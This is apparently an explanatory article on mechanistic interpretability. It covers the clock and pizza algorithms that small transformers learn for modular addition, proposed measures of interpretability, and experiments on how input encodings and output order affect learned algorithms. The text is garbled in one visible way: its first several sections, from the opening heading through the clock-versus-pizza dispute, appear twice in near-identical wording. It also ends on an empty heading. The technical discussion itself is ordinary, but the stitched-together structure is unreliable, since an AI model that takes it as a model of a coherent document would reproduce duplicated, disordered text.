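# Measuring how interpretable a learned algorithm is: circuit size, causal scrubbing, description length and compact proofs

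## Comparing networks that learned one task from different input encodings

Mechanistic interpretability researchers use a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out what procedure the network carries out. Much of their most exact work concerns small networks trained on tasks that people already understand completely, such as arithmetic with remainders. A researcher can write the inputs to such a task in several ways, train a network on each version, and ask which network learned the more interpretable algorithm. To score interpretability, researchers have proposed counting the parts of the network that carry out the task, measuring how much of the network's performance an explanation accounts for, counting the bits needed to write the explanation down, and measuring how short a proof of the network's accuracy can be. Most of these scores were developed for studying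 one network at a time, and it is not obvious that any of them can compare two networks whose inputs look different.

### One task, several encodings

Here, a task is a function from a set of objects to a set of answers, and an encoding is a way of writing the objects as input to a network. If there is a one-to-one translation between two encodings, networks trained on them have the same task, and any difference between the algorithms they learn comes from the form of the inputs or from chance in training.

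The running example is addition modulo 59, which adds two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and subtracts 59 if the total is 59 or more. For example, 40 + 30 gives 11. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 input pairs, few enough to check every one.

A *one-hot* encoding writes each number as a list of 59 entries, all zero except for a 1 in that number's place. This is equivalent to giving each number its own token, the unit of input to a transformer. A binary encoding writes each number as six binary digits, so 40 becomes 101000, and uses 59 of the 64 possible patterns. A circle encoding spaces the 59 numbers evenly around a circle, about 6.1 degrees apart, and writes each number *a* as the coordinates (cos(2πa/59), sin(2πa/59)), so 40 becomes roughly (−0.44, −0.90).

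All three encodings carry the same information, but they put different numbers close together. Any two one-hot lists are equally far apart. In binary, the consecutive numbers 31 and 32 differ in all six digits. On the circle, 58 is next to 0, so the inputs already include the wrap-around that modular addition requires, and the network has less to learn.

In principle, a translation between encodings can do all of the computation a task requires. Suppose we recode the pair (a, b) as (a+b, a−b), both modulo 59. Because 59 is odd, a and b can always be recovered from the new pair, so the translation is one-to-one. A network trained on the new code only has to copy its first input to its output, but its simplicity wouldn't be a discovery about interpretable algorithms, because the recoding has already done the addition. The three encodings above recode a and b separately, which rules out this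 trick, but milder versions of it are still possible.

### Inside a small transformer

A transformer is a neural network that represents each token in its input sequence as a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers update. The transformers in this literature are tiny. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained theirs on 80% of the 3,481 questions in addition modulo 59, mostly with vectors of 128 numbers.

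The computation starts with the *embedding*, a learned table that turns each token into a vector. With one-hot inputs this is a look-up, because multiplying a matrix by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere picks out one column.

*Attention* then moves information between positions. Each attention head computes weights over the tokens and takes the weighted sum of transformed copies of their vectors. Both the weights and the vectors depend on the inputs, so attention can multiply one input-dependent quantity by another.

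The next layer is the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), which has 512 units in a network of this width. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, adds a constant, and applies the *ReLU* function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Skip connections add the output of the attention and MLP layers to the vector each layer received.

A last matrix turns the final vector into *logits*, one score for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest score. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer.

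An *explanation* is a hypothesis about how a network computes its outputs, stated precisely enough to test. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that is claimed to perform a given behaviour. *Ablation* means replacing part of the network's internal activity with another value to see whether that part matters. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation or circuit matches what the network does. Most of the evidence for faithfulness comes from ablation. If a part is irrelevant according to an explanation, replacing its activity should change the network's outputs very little.

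The replacement value matters. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and ablated the skip connection around its MLP layer. The loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ when they set the connection to zero, and to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ when they set it to its average. Accuracy did not move in either case, so they ignored the connection from then on. Zeroing the attention heads, by contrast, sent the loss to 24.3. (Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would cost about 4.7.)

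### The clock

Nanda and colleagues found that this network adds numbers the way we add hours on a clock face, an algorithm that Zhong and colleagues later named the *clock*. For a whole-number frequency k, let w = 2πk/59 (2πk/113 for the original network).

1. The embedding places a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and b at (cos wb, sin wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles by multiplying coordinates:
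   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each candidate answer c, the output matrix takes the dot product of this new point with (cos wc, sin wc), which gives

   logit(c) = cos(w(a+b−c)).

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With k = 1, the number 40 is at 244.1 degrees and 30 is at 183.1 degrees. These angles add up to 427.1 degrees, which is the same direction as 67.1 degrees, the angle for 11.

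A single frequency separates the right answer from some wrong ones by only a small margin. At k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.994. The network therefore adds up several frequencies, so that a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at another. In the modulo-113 network, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 and −0.990 at frequency 35. That network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

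Nanda and colleagues checked this in several ways. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form above accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 MLP units with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by 3%. These results are strong evidence about which frequencies matter and what the final logits look like, but weaker evidence about how the network gets from step 1 to step 3, because a different procedure could produce very similar logits.

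### The pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained ordinary transformers and a variant with constant attention, in which every attention weight is fixed at one, so the attention layer can only add the tokens' vectors together. This removes the most natural place for the multiplications in step 2 of the clock. The variant still learned the task perfectly, using a different procedure they called the *pizza*.

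1. The embedding places a and b on a circle, as before.
2. The network averages the two points. Some trigonometry shows that the midpoint is

   cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)),

   so it lies on a line through the centre of the circle whose direction is half the angle of the sum. The MLP layer then doubles that angle, using absolute values.
3. A dot product with (cos wc, sin wc) gives

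   logit(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

With k = 1 again, the midpoint of 40 and 30 lies at 213.6 degrees, 0.86 of the way out from the centre. The numbers 10 and 1 also sum to 11, and their midpoint lies at 33.6 degrees, 0.89 of the way out. The two midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Every answer has a line like this, and the points closest to it form two opposite slices, which is where the name comes from.

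The doubling works because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. An MLP layer can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two-term version is fairly crude (at t = 22.5 degrees it gives 0.54, while cos 2t is 0.71), and trained networks do better by using more terms. Zhong and colleagues examined all the weights of one pizza network and found that 44 hidden units were used for a single circle, and that their weighted sum closely approximated the cosine. Later work treats that sum as a numerical integration.

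The extra factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| weakens the pizza algorithm's logits when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. For example, 20 and 50 also sum to 11 modulo 59, but their midpoint is only about 0.03 from the centre, so all 59 logits at that frequency are close to zero. Using several circles compensates for this. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. The ordinary-attention network reached 100% with three circles.

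The same factor makes it possible to tell the two algorithms apart from their logits alone, because a pizza's logit for the correct answer should depend on a−b and a clock's should not. Zhong and colleagues measured this with distance irrelevance, the spread of correct logits among pairs with the same difference divided by the spread among all pairs. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. They also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network's logits, one circle at a time. The clock formula explained about 75% of the variance, and the pizza formula just over 99%.

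A network trained on modular addition may use neither of the two known algorithms. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34.31% had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the paper leaves those algorithms for future study. The 34.31% figure comes from runs that mixed constant and ordinary attention in random proportions, so it is not an estimate of the rate for standard transformers.

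### Network, algorithm and explanation

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute the split between clock and pizza, arguing that both implement one more abstract procedure. In their account, a network uses a modest number of frequencies, which grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For each frequency, it has units that respond to a cluster of answers close together on that frequency's circle, and the correct answer is the one that all the clusters share. They compare this to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a graph, which is the same algorithm whether the programmer stores the nodes in a linked list or a queue.

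In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one labelled clock and one labelled pizza. They looked at the inputs to the MLP units for a single frequency. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the 3,481 questions filled a disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm, rather than lying on the edge of a circle, as expected from the clock. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

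If that is right, the description of the field's best-known reverse-engineered algorithm is wrong, even though it passed its ablation tests. But I don't think the matter is settled. The two published networks differ on distance irrelevance (0.17 against 0.85), and a shared shape at one layer doesn't make the rest of the computation identical.

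## Comparing networks that learned one task from different input encodings

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out what algorithm it runs. Much of their most exact work concerns small networks trained on tasks that people already understand completely, such as arithmetic with remainders. For such a task, a researcher can encode the inputs in several ways, train a network on each version, and ask which network learned the more interpretable algorithm. To score interpretability, researchers have proposed counting the parts of the network that perform the task, measuring how much of the network's performance an explanation accounts for, counting the bits needed to write the explanation down, and measuring how short a proof of the network's accuracy can be. It is not obvious that any of these scores can be used to compare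 two networks whose inputs are encoded differently.

### One task, several encodings

Here, a task is a function from a set of objects to a set of answers, and an encoding is a way of writing the objects as input to a network. If two encodings can be translated one-to-one, networks that use them are trained on the same task, so any difference between the algorithms they learn comes from the encoding or from chance in training.

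The running example is addition modulo 59, which adds two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and subtracts 59 if the total is 59 or more. For example, 40 + 30 gives 11. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 input pairs, few enough to check every one.

A *one-hot* encoding writes each number as a list of 59 entries, with a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else. This amounts to giving each number its own token, which is one unit of a transformer's input. A binary encoding writes each number with six binary digits, so 40 becomes 101000, and uses 59 of the 64 possible patterns. A circle encoding spaces the 59 numbers evenly around a circle, about 6.1 degrees apart, and writes each number *a* as the coordinates (cos(2πa/59), sin(2πa/59)), so 40 becomes roughly (−0.44, −0.90).

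All three encodings carry the same information, but they differ in which numbers they place close together. In the one-hot encoding, any two numbers are equally far apart. In binary, the consecutive numbers 31 and 32 differ in all six digits. On the circle, 58 sits next to 0, which is the wrap-around that modular addition requires, so circle inputs give the network some of the structure it would otherwise have to learn.

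In principle, a translation between encodings can do the whole computation. Suppose someone recodes the pair (a, b) as (a+b, a−b), both modulo 59. Because 59 is odd, this translation is one-to-one, and a network trained on the new code only has to copy its first input to its output. That wouldn't count as a discovery about interpretable algorithms, because the translation has already computed the sum. The three encodings above rule this out by recoding a and b separately, but a translation can still do part of the computation.

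### Inside a small transformer

A transformer is a neural network that represents each token in a sequence as a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers update. The transformers in this literature are tiny. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained theirs on 80% of the 3,481 questions in addition modulo 59, by default with vectors of 128 numbers.

The computation starts with the *embedding*, a learned table that maps each token to a vector. With one-hot inputs this is only a look-up, since multiplying a matrix by a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere picks out one column.

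*Attention* then moves information between positions. Each attention head computes weights over the tokens and takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of their vectors. Because both the weights and the vectors depend on the inputs, attention can multiply one input-dependent quantity by another.

The next layer is the *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron), which has 512 units in a network of this width. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, adds a constant, and applies the *ReLU* function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The attention and MLP layers each use a skip connection, which adds the layer's output to the vector it received.

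A last matrix turns the final vector into *logits*, one score for each possible answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest score. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer.

An *explanation* is a hypothesis about how a network computes its outputs, stated precisely enough to test. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that is claimed to perform a given behaviour. *Ablation* means replacing part of the network's internal activity with another value to see whether that part matters. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation or circuit matches what the network does. Ablations supply much of the evidence for faithfulness, because replacing a part that is irrelevant according to the explanation should change very little.

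The choice of replacement value affects the result. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and ablated the skip connection around its MLP layer. The loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ when they set the connection to zero, and to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ when they set it to its average. Accuracy did not move in either case, so they left the connection out of their analysis. Zeroing the attention heads, by contrast, sent the loss to 24.3. (Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would cost about 4.7.)

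### The clock

Nanda and colleagues described an algorithm in this network that adds numbers the way a clock face does, and Zhong and colleagues later named it the *clock*. The frequency k is a whole number, and w = 2πk/59 (2πk/113 for the original network).

1. The embedding places a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and b at (cos wb, sin wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

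   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each candidate answer c, the output matrix takes the dot product of this new point with (cos wc, sin wc), which gives

   logit(c) = cos(w(a+b−c)).

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With k = 1, the number 40 is at 244.1 degrees and 30 is at 183.1 degrees. The angles add up to 427.1 degrees, which is the same direction as 67.1 degrees, the angle of 11.

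A single frequency favors the right answer by only a small margin. At k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.994. The network therefore adds up several frequencies, and wrong answers that score high on one score low on another. In the modulo-113 network, which used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 and −0.990 at frequency 35.

Nanda and colleagues checked this in several ways. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form above accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 MLP units with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by 3%. These results are strong evidence about which frequencies matter and what the final logits look like, but weaker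 evidence about the route from step 1 to step 3, because a different procedure could produce very similar logits.

### The pizza

Zhong and colleagues found such a procedure, which they called the *pizza*. Alongside ordinary transformers, they trained a variant with constant attention, fixing every attention weight at one so that the attention layer could only add the tokens' vectors together. This removed the most natural place for the multiplications in step 2 of the clock, but the variant still learned the task perfectly by using the pizza.

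1. The embedding places a and b on a circle, as before.
2. The network averages the two points. Some trigonometry shows that the midpoint is

   cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)),

   so it lies on a line through the centre of the circle whose direction is half the angle of the sum. The MLP layer then doubles that angle, using absolute values.
3. A dot product with (cos wc, sin wc) gives

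   logit(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

With k = 1 again, the midpoint of 40 and 30 lies at 213.6 degrees, 0.86 of the way out from the centre. The numbers 10 and 1 also sum to 11, and their midpoint lies on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side, at 33.6 degrees and 0.89 of the way out. Every answer has a line like this, and the points closest to it form two opposite slices, which is where the name comes from.

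The doubling works because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. An MLP layer can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two-term version is fairly crude (at t = 22.5 degrees it gives 0.54, while the true value is 0.71), and trained networks do better by using more terms. Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of one pizza network in detail and found that 44 hidden units served a single circle, and that their weighted sum tracked the cosine closely. Later work treats that sum as a numerical integration.

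The extra factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| makes the pizza algorithm unreliable for some pairs of inputs. The numbers 20 and 50 also sum to 11 modulo 59, but they sit almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is about 0.03 from the centre and all 59 logits at that frequency are close to zero. Circles at other frequencies can compensate. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to one circle, it got 32.8% of questions right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while the ordinary-attention network got 100%.

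The same factor makes it possible to tell the two algorithms apart from their logits, because the logit for the correct answer should depend on a−b in a pizza but not in a clock. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with distance irrelevance, which is the average spread of correct logits among pairs with the same difference, divided by the spread among all pairs. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. They also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network's logits, one circle at a time. The clock formula explained about 75% of the variance, and the pizza formula just over 99%.

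The two algorithms do not account for every network that learns this task. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that learned it perfectly had circular embeddings, though these runs mixed constant and ordinary attention in random proportions, so this is not the rate for standard transformers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. Someone who trains a new network on modular addition therefore cannot assume that it will use one of the two known algorithms.

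### Network, algorithm and explanation

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute the split between clock and pizza. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both implement a single, more abstract procedure. In their account, a network uses a modest number of frequencies, which grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For each frequency, it has units that respond to a cluster of answers close together on that frequency's circle, and the correct answer is the one that the clusters have in common. The paper compares this to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a graph, which is the same algorithm whether the programmer uses a linked list or a queue.

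In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one labelled clock and one labelled pizza. They looked at the inputs to the MLP units for a single frequency. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the 3,481 questions filled out a disc, as expected for the pizza algorithm. The clock algorithm would have put them on the circle's edge. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

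If they are right, the clock is an incorrect description that passed a careful set of ablation tests. The dispute is probably not settled, because Zhong and colleagues' two example networks scored very differently on distance irrelevance, and networks that share a shape at one layer can still differ in the rest of their computation. Even so, the dispute shows that "how interpretable is it?" can mean three different things.

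A measurement can describe a network, an algorithm or an explanation. A network is a fixed set of weights. Many networks can share an algorithm, and whether it counts as one algorithm or two depends on how finely someone distinguishes algorithms. An explanation is whatever a particular researcher managed to write down. The figures of 75% and 99% above describe two explanations of the same network, the number of multiplications in the clock describes an algorithm, and the number of weights describes a network. Most of the available scores are computed from an explanation, so using them to decide which network learned the more interpretable algorithm requires an argument that the score also applies to the algorithm.

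### What a person could simulate

An older tradition defines interpretability by what a person can do. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed that for a model to be fully understood, a person should be able to use the input and parameters to work through every calculation in reasonable time. He called this *simulatability*, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by it. Lipton saw that simulatability may refer to either the size of the whole model or the amount of computation behind one prediction. These can differ, since a decision tree can have thousands of nodes but only a short path from root to leaf. "Reasonable" is also subjective, though he thought human limits kept the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude.

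The clock explanation does fairly well by this standard because a person can simulate it by hand, although the work is tedious. With five frequencies and 59 candidate answers, computing one sum takes 295 cosines. A person can't realistically simulate the network itself, since its MLP layer alone needs more than 130,000 multiplications.

Simulatability is hard to test on people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and noted that no specific protocol exists for measuring this. Such a test would fail on modular addition, because anyone who can add will predict the network's answers without knowing anything about the circles in its algorithm.

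Lipton's companion notion, *decomposability*, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. He pointed out that this disqualifies some models with heavily engineered features, because their inputs are not interpretable. The choice of encoding therefore affects how decomposable a network is even before training. Most people can read six binary digits more easily than a pair of coordinates, even though the coordinates require somewhat less computation from the network.

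### What a ranking requires

A measure needs a common scale to rank networks across encodings. A pair of numbers takes up 118 input values in the one-hot encoding, 12 in binary and 4 on the circle, so a count of input connections would favour the circle regardless of what the networks learned. The measure also has to specify whether it counts the complexity of converting the numbers into each encoding. If it doesn't, the encoding (a+b, a−b) will always rank first.

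The explanations being compared must also be equally faithful. For the constant-attention network, the clock formula is clearly a worse account than the pizza formula, but it would rank higher on length alone because it is one factor shorter. To avoid this, one can compare sizes at a fixed level of faithfulness, or compare whole trade-off curves, which give the best faithfulness attainable at each size. Low loss does not guarantee faithfulness. The five-cosine approximation that Nanda and colleagues fitted had a loss of 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, well below the network's own 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so it did the task better than the network it was supposed to describe.

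Chance also affects these comparisons, because training starts from random weights set by a seed. Nanda and colleagues repeated their main experiment with four other seeds. The main network used five key frequencies, three of the others used four, and one used three. The frequencies themselves were different each time. Each frequency takes up two directions in the network's activity, so the number of directions ranged from six to ten even though the encoding, task and architecture were the same. A difference of that size between a one-hot network and a binary one would mean very little unless it held up over several seeds of each.

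The hardest requirement is that the score should not depend on how cleverly the analyst searched, as modular multiplication shows. Networks learn this task well, but earlier analyses found that their weights used a dense mixture of all frequencies, and the algorithm looked less interpretable than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the analysts' choice of a Fourier transform suited to addition. With the transform that fits multiplication, the embedding becomes sparse, the units group cleanly by frequency, and the analysis shows that the network multiplies by adding exponents. Modulo 59, for instance, every number from 1 to 58 is a power of 2, so 8 × 32 becomes 2³ × 2⁵ = 2⁸, and the network only has to add 3 and 5.

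Replacing each number by its exponent is a one-to-one translation, so it amounts to a change of input encoding. If the networks had been trained on exponents from the start, the addition would have been easy to see, and a score based on the explanations then available would have ranked them far above networks trained on ordinary numbers. Some of that gap would have come from what the analysts had noticed rather than from the networks themselves. The same bias could affect the running example, because researchers have been analyzing networks with one token per number since at least 2023, and a binary network may look messy only because fewer people have studied it.

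## What experiments show when only the encoding changes

Ranking the algorithms that two encodings produce is useful only if the algorithms differ. In the cleanest of several experiments on this, researchers keep the mathematical objects and the question fixed and change only how they write the objects down. The encoding often greatly affects how quickly a network learns, but its effect on the algorithm varies by task.

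### Six ways to write a permutation

A permutation rearranges the numbers from 1 to n. Mathematicians have several standard notations for permutations, and *PermuFormer* (Kvinge, 2026) uses six of them as encodings. The table uses each one to write the permutation that sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 2, 4 to 5 and 5 to 4.

| Encoding | The example | What is easy to read off |
|---|---|---|
| One-line notation (the images of 1 to 5 in order) | 3 1 2 5 4 | Which numbers stay in place |
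| Cycle notation (follow each number until it returns) | (1 3 2)(4 5) | The number of cycles |
| Inversion vector (for each number, how many larger ones come before it) | 1 1 0 1 0 | The number of inversions, by adding |
| Lehmer code (for each position, how many smaller entries come after it) | 2 0 0 1 0 | The number of inversions, by adding |
| Reduced Coxeter word (a shortest list of swaps of neighbours) | s₂ s₁ s₄ | The number of inversions, by counting |
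| RSK representative (two triangular-style number tables, or tableaux) | 1 2 4 / 3 5 and 1 3 4 / 2 5 | The longest increasing subsequence, from the first row |

An inversion is a pair of entries in the wrong order. The example has three, because 3 comes before both 1 and 2, and 5 comes before 4. An increasing subsequence is a selection of entries whose values increase from left to right, such as 1, 2, 5. The longest one here has three entries.

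Each of the six encodings fully determines the permutation, but some conversions between them do part of the computation, as recoding (a, b) into (a+b, a−b) did for modular addition. For example, converting one-line notation into tableaux also computes the length of the longest increasing subsequence.

Scullen, Kvinge and Jenne (2026), in *Probing the effect of data representation on transformer learning*, trained small transformers on several encodings of the same permutations and compared the networks in three ways. They trained linear probes, which are linear functions that predict some quantity from a network's internal vectors. If a probe predicts well on new examples, the quantity is available at that point in the network in a simple form. They also ablated attention heads to see which ones each network needed, and used similarity measures to compare internal vectors across encodings.

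Networks that computed the length of the longest increasing subsequence learned similar internal computations from different encodings. Results varied more for other statistics, where some networks learned algorithms specific to their encoding.

A plausible explanation is that some encodings offer shortcuts. A network that receives cycle notation can count cycles by counting brackets, while one that receives one-line notation needs a different algorithm, which traces each cycle from number to number. For the longest increasing subsequence, most encodings offer no such shortcut. Networks that receive them have to work out the relative order of the entries, and the remaining problem is then the same for all of them. If this is right, tableaux should be the exception, because a network that receives them only has to measure the length of a row. This is a conjecture, but Kvinge's probing results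 fit it.

### Accuracy mostly reflects the amount of data

Kvinge also trained separate networks with the same architecture from scratch on each encoding. In one task, the network received a permutation of nine elements and had to find the largest difference between the first and last entries of any *3412 pattern* in it. A 3412 pattern is a set of four entries that, from left to right, are the third smallest, largest, smallest and second smallest of the four. The training set had 12,159 examples balanced across three answers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

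Accuracy was 98.9% for one-line notation, 92.3% for the Lehmer code and 91.8% for the inversion vector. It was lower for Coxeter words (73.3%), tableaux (64.1%) and cycle notation (55.2%). Each figure is an average of three runs, with a 95% confidence interval of less than five percentage points either way, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

These numbers don't rank the algorithms. A network with 55.2% accuracy has not learned a correct algorithm for the task, so there is little to compare with the one-line network's algorithm. Such gaps can also close with more data. On a simpler pattern task with only 241 training examples, the accuracy of networks trained from scratch ranged from 83.4% to 94.8% depending on the encoding, but with a larger training set every type of model Kvinge tested came close to 100%.

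An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Permutations as a testbed for studying the effect of input representations* (2025), reached a similar conclusion. Performance on an encoding could vary a lot with the number of examples and the architecture, but with enough examples networks learned most tasks from any encoding. Networks that reach the same accuracy may still use different algorithms, and accuracy can't detect that difference.

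### One network that reads every encoding

Kvinge's main network, PermuFormer, is a single transformer with 75 million parameters that handles all six encodings. It trained on 39.8 million examples of 306 tasks, with permutations of 2 to 11 elements. Because the same weights process every encoding, differences in internal activity between encodings can't come from different random seeds. But training one network on all six encodings favors reusing the same mechanisms across them, so the results may understate how much separately trained networks would differ.

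On many tasks, PermuFormer writes intermediate work before its answer. For example, when asked for the number of inversions, it first writes a Coxeter word. Kvinge fitted linear probes at five stages, from the last token of the question to the token just before the answer.

Probes for the number of cycles scored well at the end of the question when the permutation was in cycle notation, but in the other encodings they scored well only much later, while the network was generating its output. Probes for the longest increasing subsequence scored well early only with tableaux. Each property became linearly readable first in the encoding from which a person could read it most easily.

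However, a property that a linear probe can read only late was not necessarily computed late. Averaged over encodings, probes could read the number of inversions before the network had written anything, but they could read its parity (whether the number is odd or even) only once the network was writing its intermediate work. The number of inversions determines the parity, so the information was there earlier, but not in a form that a linear probe could use. If the counts 0, 1, 2, 3 lie in order along a line, odd and even numbers alternate, so no single cut-off separates them.

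Kvinge then compared the encodings' internal vectors directly, using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Let X and Y be two tables of internal vectors, with one row per permutation and the average of each column subtracted. In its linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of vectors have the same shape up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

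The comparison used 100 examples with nine-element permutations and took vectors from the sixth of the network's twelve blocks, at the first generated token. The other encodings scored close to 1 against one-line notation when the task was to compare two permutations in Bruhat order, a standard way of ordering permutations, but below 0.5 when it was to multiply a permutation by a swap of neighbours. Kvinge concludes that the network doesn't have a universal representation of permutations, and conjectures that it aligns the encodings for some tasks and keeps them separate for others.

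The output format may explain part of this contrast. A Bruhat comparison has the same true-or-false answer in every encoding, but the product of two permutations is a permutation, so its symbols depend on the encoding. The network's internal vectors could differ between encodings because it must output different symbols, even if it computes the product in the same way.

A more basic problem is that two networks can also get a low similarity score when they run the same algorithm. Suppose two idealised networks both do modular addition with the clock algorithm, one using frequency 14 and the other frequency 35. Each network's embedding places the numbers on a circle, but the coordinates of one circle are uncorrelated with those of the other, so the linear CKA between them is exactly 0, the lowest possible score. This could easily happen in practice, since Nanda and colleagues found different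 frequencies in every seed they trained. A low score between two encodings is only informative if networks that share an encoding score higher.

### Output order is a separate variable

Many arithmetic experiments that seem to be about encoding actually change how the network writes its answer. These transformers produce answers one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Changing the order of the output therefore changes what the network must compute at each step and which partial results it can use.

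*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) tests the effects of input and output formats separately. It trains small transformers on three-digit addition, such as 347 + 231 = 578, with either one token per digit or one token per number. The networks share the same architecture, training data and optimiser, and the experiment uses ten seeds. Tokenization affects both performance and how training proceeds. When the input and output formats vary independently, most of the effect comes from the output.

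Output order alone can determine whether a network learns a task. *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (Sato, Kawamoto and Kera, 2025) uses six tasks in which each answer depends on the one before it. In one of them, each output is the previous output plus the next input, or zero if that total is negative, so the inputs 3, −5, 4 give 3, 0, 4. A network that writes these answers forwards does one small calculation per step, but a network that writes them backwards has to work through the whole chain before it can produce the first token. With sequences of length 20, networks trained on the forward order got 99.6% to 100% of sequences completely right across the six tasks, while networks trained on the reverse order got 0.1% to 9.4%.

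Sato and colleagues also developed a way to find good orders automatically. They briefly train a small transformer on a mixture of orders and keep the orders whose loss falls fastest. On integer multiplication, this recovered the order that earlier work had found efficient. It puts the last digit first, which suits the schoolbook method of carrying from right to left.

Writing the answer in reverse does not suit every arithmetic task. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add four numbers between 0 and 999. Their main network had about 10.6 million parameters and read one digit per token. For 349 + 102 + 382 + 907, the networks learned to write the answer in plain order (1740), in reverse (0471), or in one of two scrambled orders (7104 and 4017). In every format, they learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, the opposite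 of the schoolbook method. Networks also converged faster with plain order than with reverse order.

Changing the input encoding by reversing the digits within each of the four numbers did not change the order of learning, with either plain or reversed outputs.

Their explanation relies on *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The hundreds digit of a single input number gives some information about the thousands digit of the total, but the number's units digit gives none about the total's units digit, because the other three numbers are random. Lower digits become informative only in combination with the carries, which the network has to represent first. Reversing the digits moves these correlations to different positions without changing their strength, which would explain why the order of learning did not change.

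An ablation of the training data supports this account. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of each answer with a random digit from 0 to 3, the network's error rate on the lower digits stayed near the 90% expected from guessing. It also stayed near 90% when the answers were correct but the network got no training signal on the thousands digit, so the random labels themselves did not cause the failure.

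The result holds for several seeds and model sizes, but not for every architecture. With two other methods of marking token positions, the networks still had not learned the units digit after more than two million training steps. So for this task, changing the network had more effect than changing the input encoding.

Zhao and colleagues measured error rates and statistical dependence but did not identify any circuits. Their experiment shows that reversing the input leaves the course of learning largely intact, but it does not show that the algorithm stays the same, because two networks can learn digits in the same order and still compute them differently.

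### Whether networks translate the input first

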